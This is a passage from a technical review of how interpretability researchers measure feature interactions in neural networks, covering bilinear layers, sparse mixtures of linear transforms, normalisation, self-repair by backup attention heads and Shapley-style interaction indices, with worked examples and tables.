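where $n$ runs over the neurons. The entry $Q_{ij}$ says how inputs $i$ and $j$ jointly affect that output. Stacking these matrices for all the output dimensions gives a third-order tensor, which is an array of numbers with three indices, two for the inputs and one for the output. The tensor describes the layer exactly on every prompt. Given SAEs for the layer's input and output, researchers can rewrite it so that each entry links two input features to one output feature.

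The tensor is large, so Pearce and colleagues simplify it one output direction at a time, with a method that an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), also used. They split $Q$ into eigenvectors $q_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$x^{\top} Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2$$

For the product $ab$, the eigenvalues are $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the decomposition is

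$$ab = \tfrac{1}{4}(a+b)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(a-b)^2$$

The two squares cancel when only one input is on. When both are on, the first square equals 1 after scaling and the second is zero. Because the eigenvectors contribute separately, it is easy to keep the largest few and drop the rest. The interaction between $a$ and $b$ is still present inside the squares, much as rewriting XOR as a function of one sum moved its interaction into the outer function.

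Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a few of them reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In another test, the classifier's labels depended on an image's similarity to a hidden target image or to its negative. The researchers recovered the target from the weights using a single eigenvector. They also used eigenvectors to construct patterns that made the digit classifier misclassify its inputs, which is evidence that the eigenvectors affect its decisions.

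They then trained a six-layer bilinear language model with 33 million parameters on simple stories. One output feature promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation. Its largest interactions paired negation features with features for negative sentiment, and neither kind had much effect through its own square, so the feature is close to an AND of the two. The feature's interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as they would be for the product $ab$. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

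The researchers say they picked this example by hand, but they also looked at many features in three language models of up to 335 million parameters. For most output features, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's activation on inputs where the feature was active. This measure leaves out inputs where the approximation wrongly predicts activity. The result also depends heavily on the SAE. In one set of SAEs, training for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The interactions may therefore look simple partly because of how the researchers obtained the features.

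Using bilinear layers can slightly reduce performance. A small language model with SwiGLU layers reached the loss of its bilinear counterpart in 6% fewer passes through the data, but the two had almost equal losses after the same computing time. Pearce and colleagues tried converting an existing SwiGLU model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually straightening its activation function. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same training with its activation function unchanged. As with other retrained models, the decomposition explains the converted model, not the original.

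The exact description also covers only one layer at a time. Feeding one bilinear layer into another produces products of up to four inputs, and each further layer can double that number. If there is normalisation between the layers, the combined function is no longer a polynomial.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

A transcoder feature always adds the same direction to the output, however the other features are set. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, propose a replacement for MLP layers in which a gate controls a whole linear map:

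$$f(x) = \sum_m \phi(e_m \cdot x - b_m)\, U_m V_m\, x$$

For each transform $m$, the vector $e_m$ is the direction that opens the gate, $b_m$ is the gate's threshold, and $\phi$ is an activation function. The matrices $U_m$ and $V_m$ together form a linear map of limited rank, so it can write to only a limited number of independent directions. An open gate applies this map to $x$, so what it adds depends on $x$. One transform could in principle turn every feature for a country into the feature for its capital, whereas a transcoder might need a separate feature for each country.

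The Anthropic group was responding to the addition graphs described earlier, in which transcoders had a separate feature for each combination of last digits. The group suspects that the model uses a more compact geometric method, and that transcoders would need an astronomical number of features to cover a whole model.

Training resembles that of a transcoder. It penalises each gate's activation multiplied by the overall size of its linear map, so that few transforms are active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best results came from combining transforms of ranks from 512 down to 32, with twice as many transforms each time the rank halved.

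On the middle layer of Haiku, mixtures had a lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. The smallest mixtures did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. This comparison favours the mixtures, because a transform of rank 512 counts as one active unit even though it can do far more than one transcoder feature.

A second test compared the layers' Jacobians, which contain the derivative of every output with respect to every input. In the 18-layer research model, the mixtures' Jacobians matched those of the original MLP better than the transcoders' did, so the mixtures responded to small input changes more like the original. This is partly because the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian cannot exceed the number of active features. Matching the Jacobian matters for interactions because edge weights are also derivatives.

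In an attribution graph, each edge between two SAE features can carry a label for the transforms it passes through. Unlike an ordinary edge weight, the label shows that the edge depends on a gate. Explaining why the gate was open requires a further attribution, from the active features to $e_m$.

The conditions that activate a transform are about as interpretable as transcoder features, but its effect is harder to describe. Lindsey and colleagues tried listing each transform's most strongly connected pairs of input and output features, and found the lists difficult to interpret. Graphs for particular prompts worked better, although many edges passed through transforms for common words such as "is". In one case, a "France" feature fed a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform. If the same feature both activates a transform and is an input to it, taking gradients through both paths would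 count the feature twice, as in a gated neuron. The group describes the work as preliminary.

### Normalisation as an interaction

A layer usually receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. The common version, RMSNorm, divides every entry of an $n$-dimensional vector by its root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Layer normalisation, the older version, also subtracts the mean. In both versions, the effect of one feature depends on the size of the rest of the vector.

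Suppose two features at right angles have activations 3 and 4, so their combined vector has length 5. Dividing by this length, which differs from the root mean square only by a constant factor, gives the first feature a normalised value of 0.6. Removing the second feature raises this value to 1. The interaction is $0.6 - 1 - 0 + 0 = -0.4$, even if no later weight responds to the second feature. Adding a third feature with activation 12 makes the length 13 and lowers the first feature's value to 0.23. Removing the feature with activation 4 now raises that value by only 0.01. The size of each pairwise interaction depends on the other features present, so normalisation creates interactions of every order.

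Gradients fail here in the opposite way to how they fail on products. Scaling the whole vector leaves its normalised value unchanged, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, so $k = 0$ in Euler's theorem and the credits add up to zero. In the example with two features, gradient times activation gives the first feature 0.384 and the second −0.384. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that attention and normalisation break the conservation of credit, and treated the attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants to restore it. Freezing the denominator gives the first feature a credit of 0.6 and the second nothing. The credits now add up to the output, but the graph no longer shows that the second feature weakens the first.

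Whether freezing improves an attribution seems to depend on the model. When Edin and colleagues stopped freezing the denominators, their score for removing the most important tokens fell on all six datasets for Llama-3.2 1B but rose on five of the six for Qwen-2.5 3B, with the largest rise from 0.63 to 0.81. However, the Qwen model's score for keeping only the most important tokens got worse on five of the six datasets.

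Single ablations may barely reveal this interaction. If a vector contains 100 orthogonal features of equal size, removing one makes the others grow by 0.5%, while removing half makes the rest grow by 41%. The effect can therefore be negligible for most pairs but still distort experiments that remove many components or one very large feature.

### Inhibition below a threshold

One feature can also control another without multiplication, by pushing it below its threshold. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose "can't answer" features are active unless "known entity" features inhibit them. The blog post *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review* points out that this could explain some invented answers, because a name such as Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when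 the model lacks the requested information.

Let $D$ be the default drive towards declining and $K$ the strength of the known-entity features. With made-up weights, a thresholded "can't answer" feature would compute $\text{ReLU}(D - 3K)$. A multiplicative gate might compute $D(1 - K)$ instead. The two behave as follows:

| $D$ | $K$ | Threshold: $\text{ReLU}(D-3K)$ | Multiplication: $D(1-K)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
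| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The first four rows are the usual measurements with each input on or off, and they give an interaction of −2 for both functions. The functions differ only at the intermediate and stronger inputs. With the threshold function, a strong enough drive overcomes the inhibition, and beyond that point the two inputs add, so raising $D$ from 4 to 6 raises the output by 2, as it would without $K$. With multiplication, $K$ always changes the effect of $D$.

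A pairwise graph can represent the threshold version exactly with a positive edge from the default drive and a negative edge from the known-entity features, provided that it includes the inactive "can't answer" feature and keeps that feature's threshold. But no choice of edges into a single thresholded node reproduces the product $D(1-K)$ over the whole range.

The graphs of Haiku can't show whether the model's inhibition is subtractive or multiplicative. Transcoder features are thresholded sums, so a graph built from them would show subtraction even if the original MLP multiplied. Distinguishing the two would require intervening on the model itself, with the known-entity features and the default drive each set to several strengths.

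## Backup components whose effect depends on what has been removed

Removing one input to an OR gate changes little because the other input is enough to produce the output. Self-repair is similar but asymmetric. In the intact model, one component produces the effect and a second contributes almost nothing, but the second takes over when a researcher ablates the first.

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while mapping the IOI circuit. When they ablated the Name Mover Heads, other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, began copying the right name to the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer during factual recall made another layer increase its effect. This surprised them because models aren't ablated in normal use, so the ability looks like a waste of parameters. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations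 of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. For many heads in the later layers, removing the head changed the output by less than the head's direct effect on it, but the repair was imperfect.

### Causes on standby

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates self-repair to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Most interpretability experiments rely on a counterfactual test, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption. If the two rocks arrive together, neither throw passes the test, and this is called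 overdetermination.

Preemption makes the primary component look less important in ablations than it is, because the backup compensates for its loss. It also makes the backup look irrelevant, because the backup has little effect while the primary is intact. Mueller emphasises the error about the backup and expects ordinary ablations to find the primary. That is reasonable if the backup compensates only partly, but if it compensates fully, ablations would miss the primary too.

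Measuring the model's output with each combination of the two components can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination, because both give the pattern of an OR gate. Telling them apart requires looking at the backup's own output while the primary is in place. In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of strict overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of parallel causes usually add up. Preemption is also easier to search for, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which new ones start to matter.

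Denoising can also find backup heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a negative interaction with the rest of the model lowers these heads' noising scores but not their denoising scores. However, denoising scores are near zero for the heads that detect repeated tokens or pass on the previous token, which matter only when other heads are active too.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues turned the search for backups into a ranking method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which appeared in July 2026. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$ of heads already known to matter. Every other head $u$ is a candidate, and the method works as follows:

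1. Run the intact model and record its logits, $z_0$.
2. Ablate $u$ alone. Its effect is $\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}$.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the logits, $z_S$.
4. Ablate $u$ as well. Its effect is now $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$.
5. Rank the candidates by how much the size of the effect has grown:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

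The size $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A shift that raises every logit equally has size zero, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Computing $\mathcal{E}$ doesn't require the right answer to any prompt.

A head that matters equally in both states scores zero, however important it is. A head whose effect reverses direction without growing also scores zero, because the score compares only sizes.

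Gong and colleagues prove that some scores computed on the intact model can't do this job. In a simplified version of their example, the output is

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is not, and $b$ is the backup's activation. A third unit, $n$, doesn't affect the output at all. Both $b$ and $n$ have activation 1. While $q = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $b$ is, so $b$ and $n$ have the same activation, the same derivative (zero) and the same ablation effect (zero). Once the primary set is gone, the output is simply $b$, and ablating the backup lowers it by 1 while ablating $n$ still does nothing. No score built from those three intact-model measurements of a single unit can separate the two.

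The proof doesn't cover scores that compare units with each other. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how closely each head's output size varied with that of the Name Movers in the intact model, and they recovered the backups almost as well as with conditional co-ablation.

A second proposition connects the method to higher-order interactions. Let $I_T$ be the Möbius coefficients of the ablation effects, starting from the intact model and treating removal as the change. Then

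$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

The left side adds up every interaction, of any order, between $u$ and members of the primary set. This follows because $\delta_{u|S}$ is the effect of removing $S$ and $u$ together minus the effect of removing $S$ alone, so every coefficient that doesn't involve $u$ cancels. With three primary heads, the sum has three pairwise terms, three third-order terms and one fourth-order term.

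Suppose that two primaries and a backup can each produce the output alone. Removing any two of the three changes nothing, so all the pairwise coefficients are zero, and only the third-order coefficient is 1. Removing the backup with one primary at a time would miss the backup's effect, which appears only when both primaries are removed first. However, this method gives only the sum of the terms involving the backup, and terms with opposite signs can cancel. It also doesn't show which primary a backup stands in for.

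### Finding the backups in the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three main Name Mover Heads as the primary set and the eight known backups as the heads to find. The model's average logit difference on their IOI prompts was 2.57. Ablation lowered it by these amounts:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
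| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects nearly add up within each group, so the non-additivity is mostly between the groups. When each group is treated as one component, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the groups' separate effects by 0.72, which makes the interaction −0.72.

Conditional co-ablation ranked the backup heads among 141 candidates with an AUROC of 0.941. Attribution scores from the intact model, which rate each head by its own effect, did worse. The best was AtP\*, a gradient method, at 0.665, while single ablations reached 0.603. Measuring effects only after removing the Name Movers gave 0.758, so much of the gain comes from comparing each head's effect before and after the removal. A gradient version of the same comparison did about as well as co-ablation, at 0.938.

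The higher-order terms contributed little on this circuit. A version that summed only the pairwise interactions reached 0.927, but it needed 567 runs of the model instead of 283. The main advantage of the exact all-order sum here is therefore that it needs less computation.

An AUROC of 0.941 also makes the ranked list of heads sound more accurate than it is. Only eight of the 141 heads were backups, and the top eight in the ranking included four of them. The top twenty included about six.

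The best evidence that the method finds something specific comes from a control that removed other heads in place of the Name Movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUROC of 0.40, so a disturbance of similar size doesn't activate the same backup heads. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, in which compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

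Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by knocking out the Name Movers, so their list may favour any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list from attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. It had five heads, three of them known backups, and the method found these with an AUROC of 0.983.

They also checked whether the selected heads carry out the repair. After removing the Name Movers, they froze the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for freezing the known backups and an average of 0.27 for freezing random heads.

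The evidence on completing the circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues define a circuit's incompleteness as the gap between the full model's drop in performance and the circuit's when the primary set is removed from both. Adding the eight selected heads to a circuit without backups reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24. But adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced it to 0.18, even though only one was a known backup. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the circuit contains the right heads.

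Removing the selected heads along with the Name Movers should also have about the same effect as removing the known backups along with the Name Movers. The logit differences after these two removals were 0.99 apart on average, only slightly better than the 1.24 for random heads. The improvement over random heads was larger for the output distributions, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47.

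### Other circuits and models

No other circuit has a comparable list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues needed something else to compare their method's ranking with. In GPT-2 small, they removed one of four types of head (Name Mover, S-Inhibition, induction or duplicate-token), then froze each remaining head to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The method's ranking correlated positively with this measure in eleven of twelve tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123, so the ranking is a poor guide to which heads do most of the repair.

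They also tested eight models from other families, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten heads chosen by the method, and measured the damage on repeated sequences of random tokens. The damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when they removed ten random heads instead of the chosen ones. This ratio averaged 6.70 over model families, but it averaged 6.86 for AtP\*, which doesn't compare two states. Removing each model's next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the chosen heads in three of the eight models. These results show that the chosen heads matter once the four strongest induction heads are gone, but not that finding them requires comparing two states.

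The main practical limit is that an analyst must supply the primary set. The set can be incomplete, since one Name Mover was enough for an AUROC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding one to the three Name Movers lowered the AUROC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Overdetermination would be even harder to handle, because if no component shows an effect alone, the analyst has nothing to start from.

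### Are the backups dormant?

The word "backup" suggests a component that waits and then switches on. The direct contributions of GPT-2 small's heads to the logit difference give a less tidy picture:

| Heads | Intact model | Name Movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| All other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups already contribute in the intact model, and they supply only about half of the compensation after other components are removed. The rest comes from heads whose net effect had been to favour the wrong name.

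Opposition of this kind can produce self-repair even in a completely linear network. Suppose one component adds 1 to the output, and a later component reads this signal and subtracts 0.4 of it, leaving an output of 0.6. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by 0.6 instead of 1. Ablating both components has a superadditive effect, as in any chain with a harmful last step, even though no backup component has become active.

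Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works roughly like this. They asked four language models whether statements were true, using pairs that differ in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. They set these core neurons to various points between their values on the two statements, from $\lambda = 1$ (unchanged) to $\lambda = -1$ (swapped), and measured what another unit $r$ contributed to the verdict:

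$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The contributions were close to linear in $\lambda$, whereas those of a component that switches on would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the unit supports the verdict more as the core weakens. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the values in between fairly well. The researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions don't describe the models as a whole. On the IOI task, the contributions of seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

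Gong and colleagues' data support this reading, although they describe the backups as dormant. When they reduced the Name Movers' output in steps of a quarter, the loss from ablating a backup rose by nearly equal amounts, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These are averages over heads and prompts, so individual cases could still have thresholds.

A linear response is still an interaction, because the unit's contribution depends on the core. An edge measured in the intact model gives only the contribution at $\lambda = 1$. Over the range that Ahmad and colleagues tested, a causal graph could represent self-repair in most of these units with one slope and a constant for each kind of statement, without a hidden switch. The linear account also complicates comparisons between ablation methods, because setting a neuron to zero or to its average corresponds to a different $\lambda$ on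 every prompt.

Standby heads and released opposition can both compensate for an ablation in the same model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve the right name on IOI and split the compensation into parts. One part came from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict and so suppress less after the ablation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of compensation. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, changes in the other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and the final normalisation for most of the rest.

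Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters made up for the whole loss, while the one with 12 billion still lost 0.38 logits. The larger model did still compensate. In a test where its direct loss was about 0.85 logits, preventing selected backup heads from responding increased the damage from 0.58 to 0.88. The researchers suggest that responses in opposite directions may partly cancel in the larger model, but they haven't tested this.

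## Interaction indices and what each one measures

Conditional co-ablation adds up a head's interactions with a set the researcher chose in advance. Researchers often don't know which features to group, and the interaction between two features can change with every combination of the others. Interaction indices condense these values into one number for each feature, pair or larger group. Most come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should share a payoff they earn together. Here the players are features and the payoff is the model's output.

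### From a model to a set function

These indices start from the set function $v(S)$ defined earlier, the output when only the features in the coalition $S$ are present. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masks some of the words in the review "Her acting never fails to impress" and records the model's score for a positive review. The six words give 64 possible coalitions. Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive credit, although these words are favourable only in combination.

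Removing a feature means putting something in its place. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) uses a fixed replacement, such as a zero vector for a word or the training average for a number. Other methods average the output over many replacements. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three ways to draw them: at random, conditional on the features that are present, or according to the causal relations between features.

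The choice can reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose a model computes $ab$, and in the data $a$ and $b$ are always equal, with both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. For the input $a = b = 1$, four common choices give:

| Replacement for absent features | Output with neither, one, both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The average, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 |
| Random draws from the data | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 |
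| Draws conditional on the present feature | 0.5, 1, 1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, $a$ being 1 already implies that $b$ is 1, so adding the second feature changes nothing. The negative interaction reflects redundancy in the data, even though the model multiplies its inputs. Individual effects have the same problem. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a linear model in which conditional replacement gives a feature with a coefficient of zero as much credit as the correlated feature the model uses.

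Conditional replacement has the advantage of avoiding inputs like $a = 1$, $b = 0$ that never occur in the data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) calls it "on-manifold" for this reason. But the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so researchers have to approximate it, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Fixed or random replacements are better for explaining what a network computes, because they don't mix the network's interactions with correlations in the data.

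Random replacement also gives the same result as averaging over fixed baselines, which *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves for Shapley values. In the example, the interaction is 1 with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and 0 with a baseline of $(1,1)$, so the average is 0.5.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known rule for dividing a payoff in 1953. For $n$ features that together form the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

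$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus i} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup i) - v(T)\big]$$

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives an equivalent description. If features are added one at a time, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the output when $i$ is added, averaged over all possible orders.

It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.
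- Symmetry: features that have the same effect in every coalition get equal values.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the output with every feature and the output with none.

The rest of this section uses the product of three binary features, $x_1x_2x_3$, as its example. The product is 1 only if all three features are present. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficient is that of the triple, which is 1. The output changes only when the last feature is added, and each feature is last in a third of the orderings, so each Shapley value is 1/3. The sum $(x_1+x_2+x_3)/3$ has the same Shapley values but no interactions, so distinguishing the two functions requires values for groups of features.

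### Four indices for groups

Let $I_S(T)$ be the interaction among the features in $S$ when those in $T$ are also present and all others are absent:

$$I_S(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|R|}\, v(T \cup R)$$

For a pair, this is the earlier four-way difference, measured with the features in $T$ present. When $T$ is empty, it equals the Möbius coefficient of $S$. In the example, the interaction between features 1 and 2 is 0 when feature 3 is absent and 1 when it is present.

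The **Shapley interaction index** is the average

$$\text{SII}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\, I_S(T)$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues credit the pairwise version to Owen, and the general version and its axioms to a 1999 paper by Grabisch and Roubens. The index treats $S$ as a single player in the random order and measures the interaction when that player arrives. In the example, feature 3 comes before the merged pair half the time, so the pair gets 1/2.

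The **Banzhaf interaction index** includes each feature outside $S$ with probability one half, so every coalition counts equally:

$$\text{BII}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} I_S(T)$$

The Banzhaf interaction index extends a value for single players that John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to analyse weighted voting. It gives every subset of the other features equal weight, so feature 3 is present half the time and the pair again gets 1/2.

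The **Shapley-Taylor index**, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, requires the researcher to choose a maximum order $k$:

$$\text{ST}_k(S) = \begin{cases} I_S(\emptyset) & \text{if } |S| < k \\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \dfrac{I_S(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}} & \text{if } |S| = k \end{cases}$$

The index gives each group smaller than $k$ its Möbius coefficient and distributes all higher-order interactions among the groups of size $k$. For those groups, it again uses a random order, but without merging the group. It measures a pair's interaction when only the features that arrived before both members are present. In the example, feature 3 comes before both other features in a third of the orders, so each pair gets 1/3 and each single feature gets 0.

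**Faith-Shap**, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, introduced, starts from approximation. Its values $E(T)$ are the coefficients that best reproduce the set function using terms of order at most $k$. They minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq N} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \leq k} E(T)\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

while matching the output exactly when no features or all features are present. With $k = 1$, the solution is the Shapley value.

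In the example with $k = 2$, symmetry leaves one value $s$ for each single feature and one value $p$ for each pair, and the exact match requires $3s + 3p = 1$. The six partial coalitions have equal weight, and their predictions, $s$ with one feature present and $2s + p$ with two, should be as close as possible to 0. The solution is $s = -1/6$ and $p = 1/2$, which gives predictions of $-1/6$ and $1/6$. The negative $s$ offsets the pair terms, which would otherwise give predictions of $1/2$ with two features present and $3/2$ with all three. It doesn't mean that a feature ever lowers the output.

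Together, the values for the product of three are:

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | The triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | – | – | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 7/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 13/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order two | 0 | 1/3 | – | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 1 |

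### Why the axioms don't settle the choice

For single features, the four axioms leave only the Shapley value. Extended to groups, they allow many different indices, so each proposal adds a condition or gives up efficiency:

| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Efficiency | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | yes | no | recursive |
| Banzhaf interaction | yes | no | recursive, 2-efficiency |
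| Shapley-Taylor | yes | yes | interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | best fit to the set function |

The recursive axiom sets a pair's interaction equal to one feature's value when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is always absent. Under 2-efficiency, merging two features produces one whose value is the sum of theirs. Interaction distribution forbids assigning any of the output of a product of features to a proper subset with fewer than $k$ features.

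Dhamdhere and colleagues object to the Shapley interaction index because it isn't efficient. For a product of $n$ features, its pairwise values add up to $n/2$, although the output is 1. An analyst who read these values as shares of the output would overestimate the role of interactions, and the error would grow with $n$.

Tsai and colleagues object to Shapley-Taylor because it measures small groups only in isolation. In one of their examples, eleven people work on a task. A person working alone achieves nothing, but in a group each person contributes 1 unit and each pair loses 0.1 units through poor cooperation. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, which makes cooperation look beneficial. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091, much closer to the 1 and −0.1 built into the example. The Shapley interaction index gives 0.5 and 0.

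Both objections are reasonable, but they concern different uses. Faith-Shap is better for predicting outputs across many coalitions with a few low-order terms. Shapley-Taylor is better for keeping small groups' own effects separate from higher-order ones, since it leaves their Möbius coefficients unchanged. Analysts should still interpret its highest-order terms carefully, because the higher-order effects accumulate there.

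### Which coalitions count

The indices for pairs are easier to compare if every other feature is present independently with probability $p$. Let $J(p)$ be the pair's expected interaction. For the product of three features, $J(p) = p$, because the pair interacts only when the third feature is present. For a product of four, $J(p) = p^2$. For the majority of three, the pair's interaction is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, so $J(p) = 1 - 2p$.

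Tsai and colleagues and Dhamdhere and colleagues give formulas that turn each index into an average of $J$:

| Measure for a pair | Formula | Product of three | Product of four | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | $J(0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order two | $\int_0^1 2(1-p)J(p)\,dp$ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Shapley interaction | $\int_0^1 J(p)\,dp$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
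| Banzhaf interaction | $J(1/2)$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | $\int_0^1 6p(1-p)J(p)\,dp$ | 1/2 | 3/10 | 0 |
| Interaction in the intact model | $J(1)$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Three of the indices give the same value for the product of three, but only because $J$ is a straight line in that case and their weights are symmetric around one half. Their values differ for the product of four.

Jointly ablating two features from an otherwise complete model measures the quantity in the last row, apart from the sign. The averages in the rows above also include coalitions where other features are missing. For a feature pair that matters only when eight others are present, $J(1)$ is 1 but the Banzhaf index is $1/2^8$, or about 0.004.

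In the majority column, the pair's interaction is never zero, but its two values cancel when averaged in three of the indices. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this a defect of the Shapley interaction index, because no single feature can produce a majority. At order two, their own index gives the product and the majority the same values, 0 for each feature and 1/3 for each pair. Faith-Shap distinguishes these two functions, but it gives the majority the same values as the additive function $(x_1+x_2+x_3)/3$, which are 1/3 for each feature and 0 for each pair.

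### The Fourier transform of a set function

Möbius coefficients write a set function as a sum of products, each of which is 1 when all its features are present. The Fourier transform uses parities instead. For each set $S$, the parity term is +1 if an even number of its features are present and −1 if the number is odd:

$$v(R) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} F(S)\,(-1)^{|R \cap S|}, \qquad F(S) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{R \subseteq N} (-1)^{|R \cap S|}\, v(R)$$

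Kang and colleagues list formulas that convert these coefficients into the other measures, including

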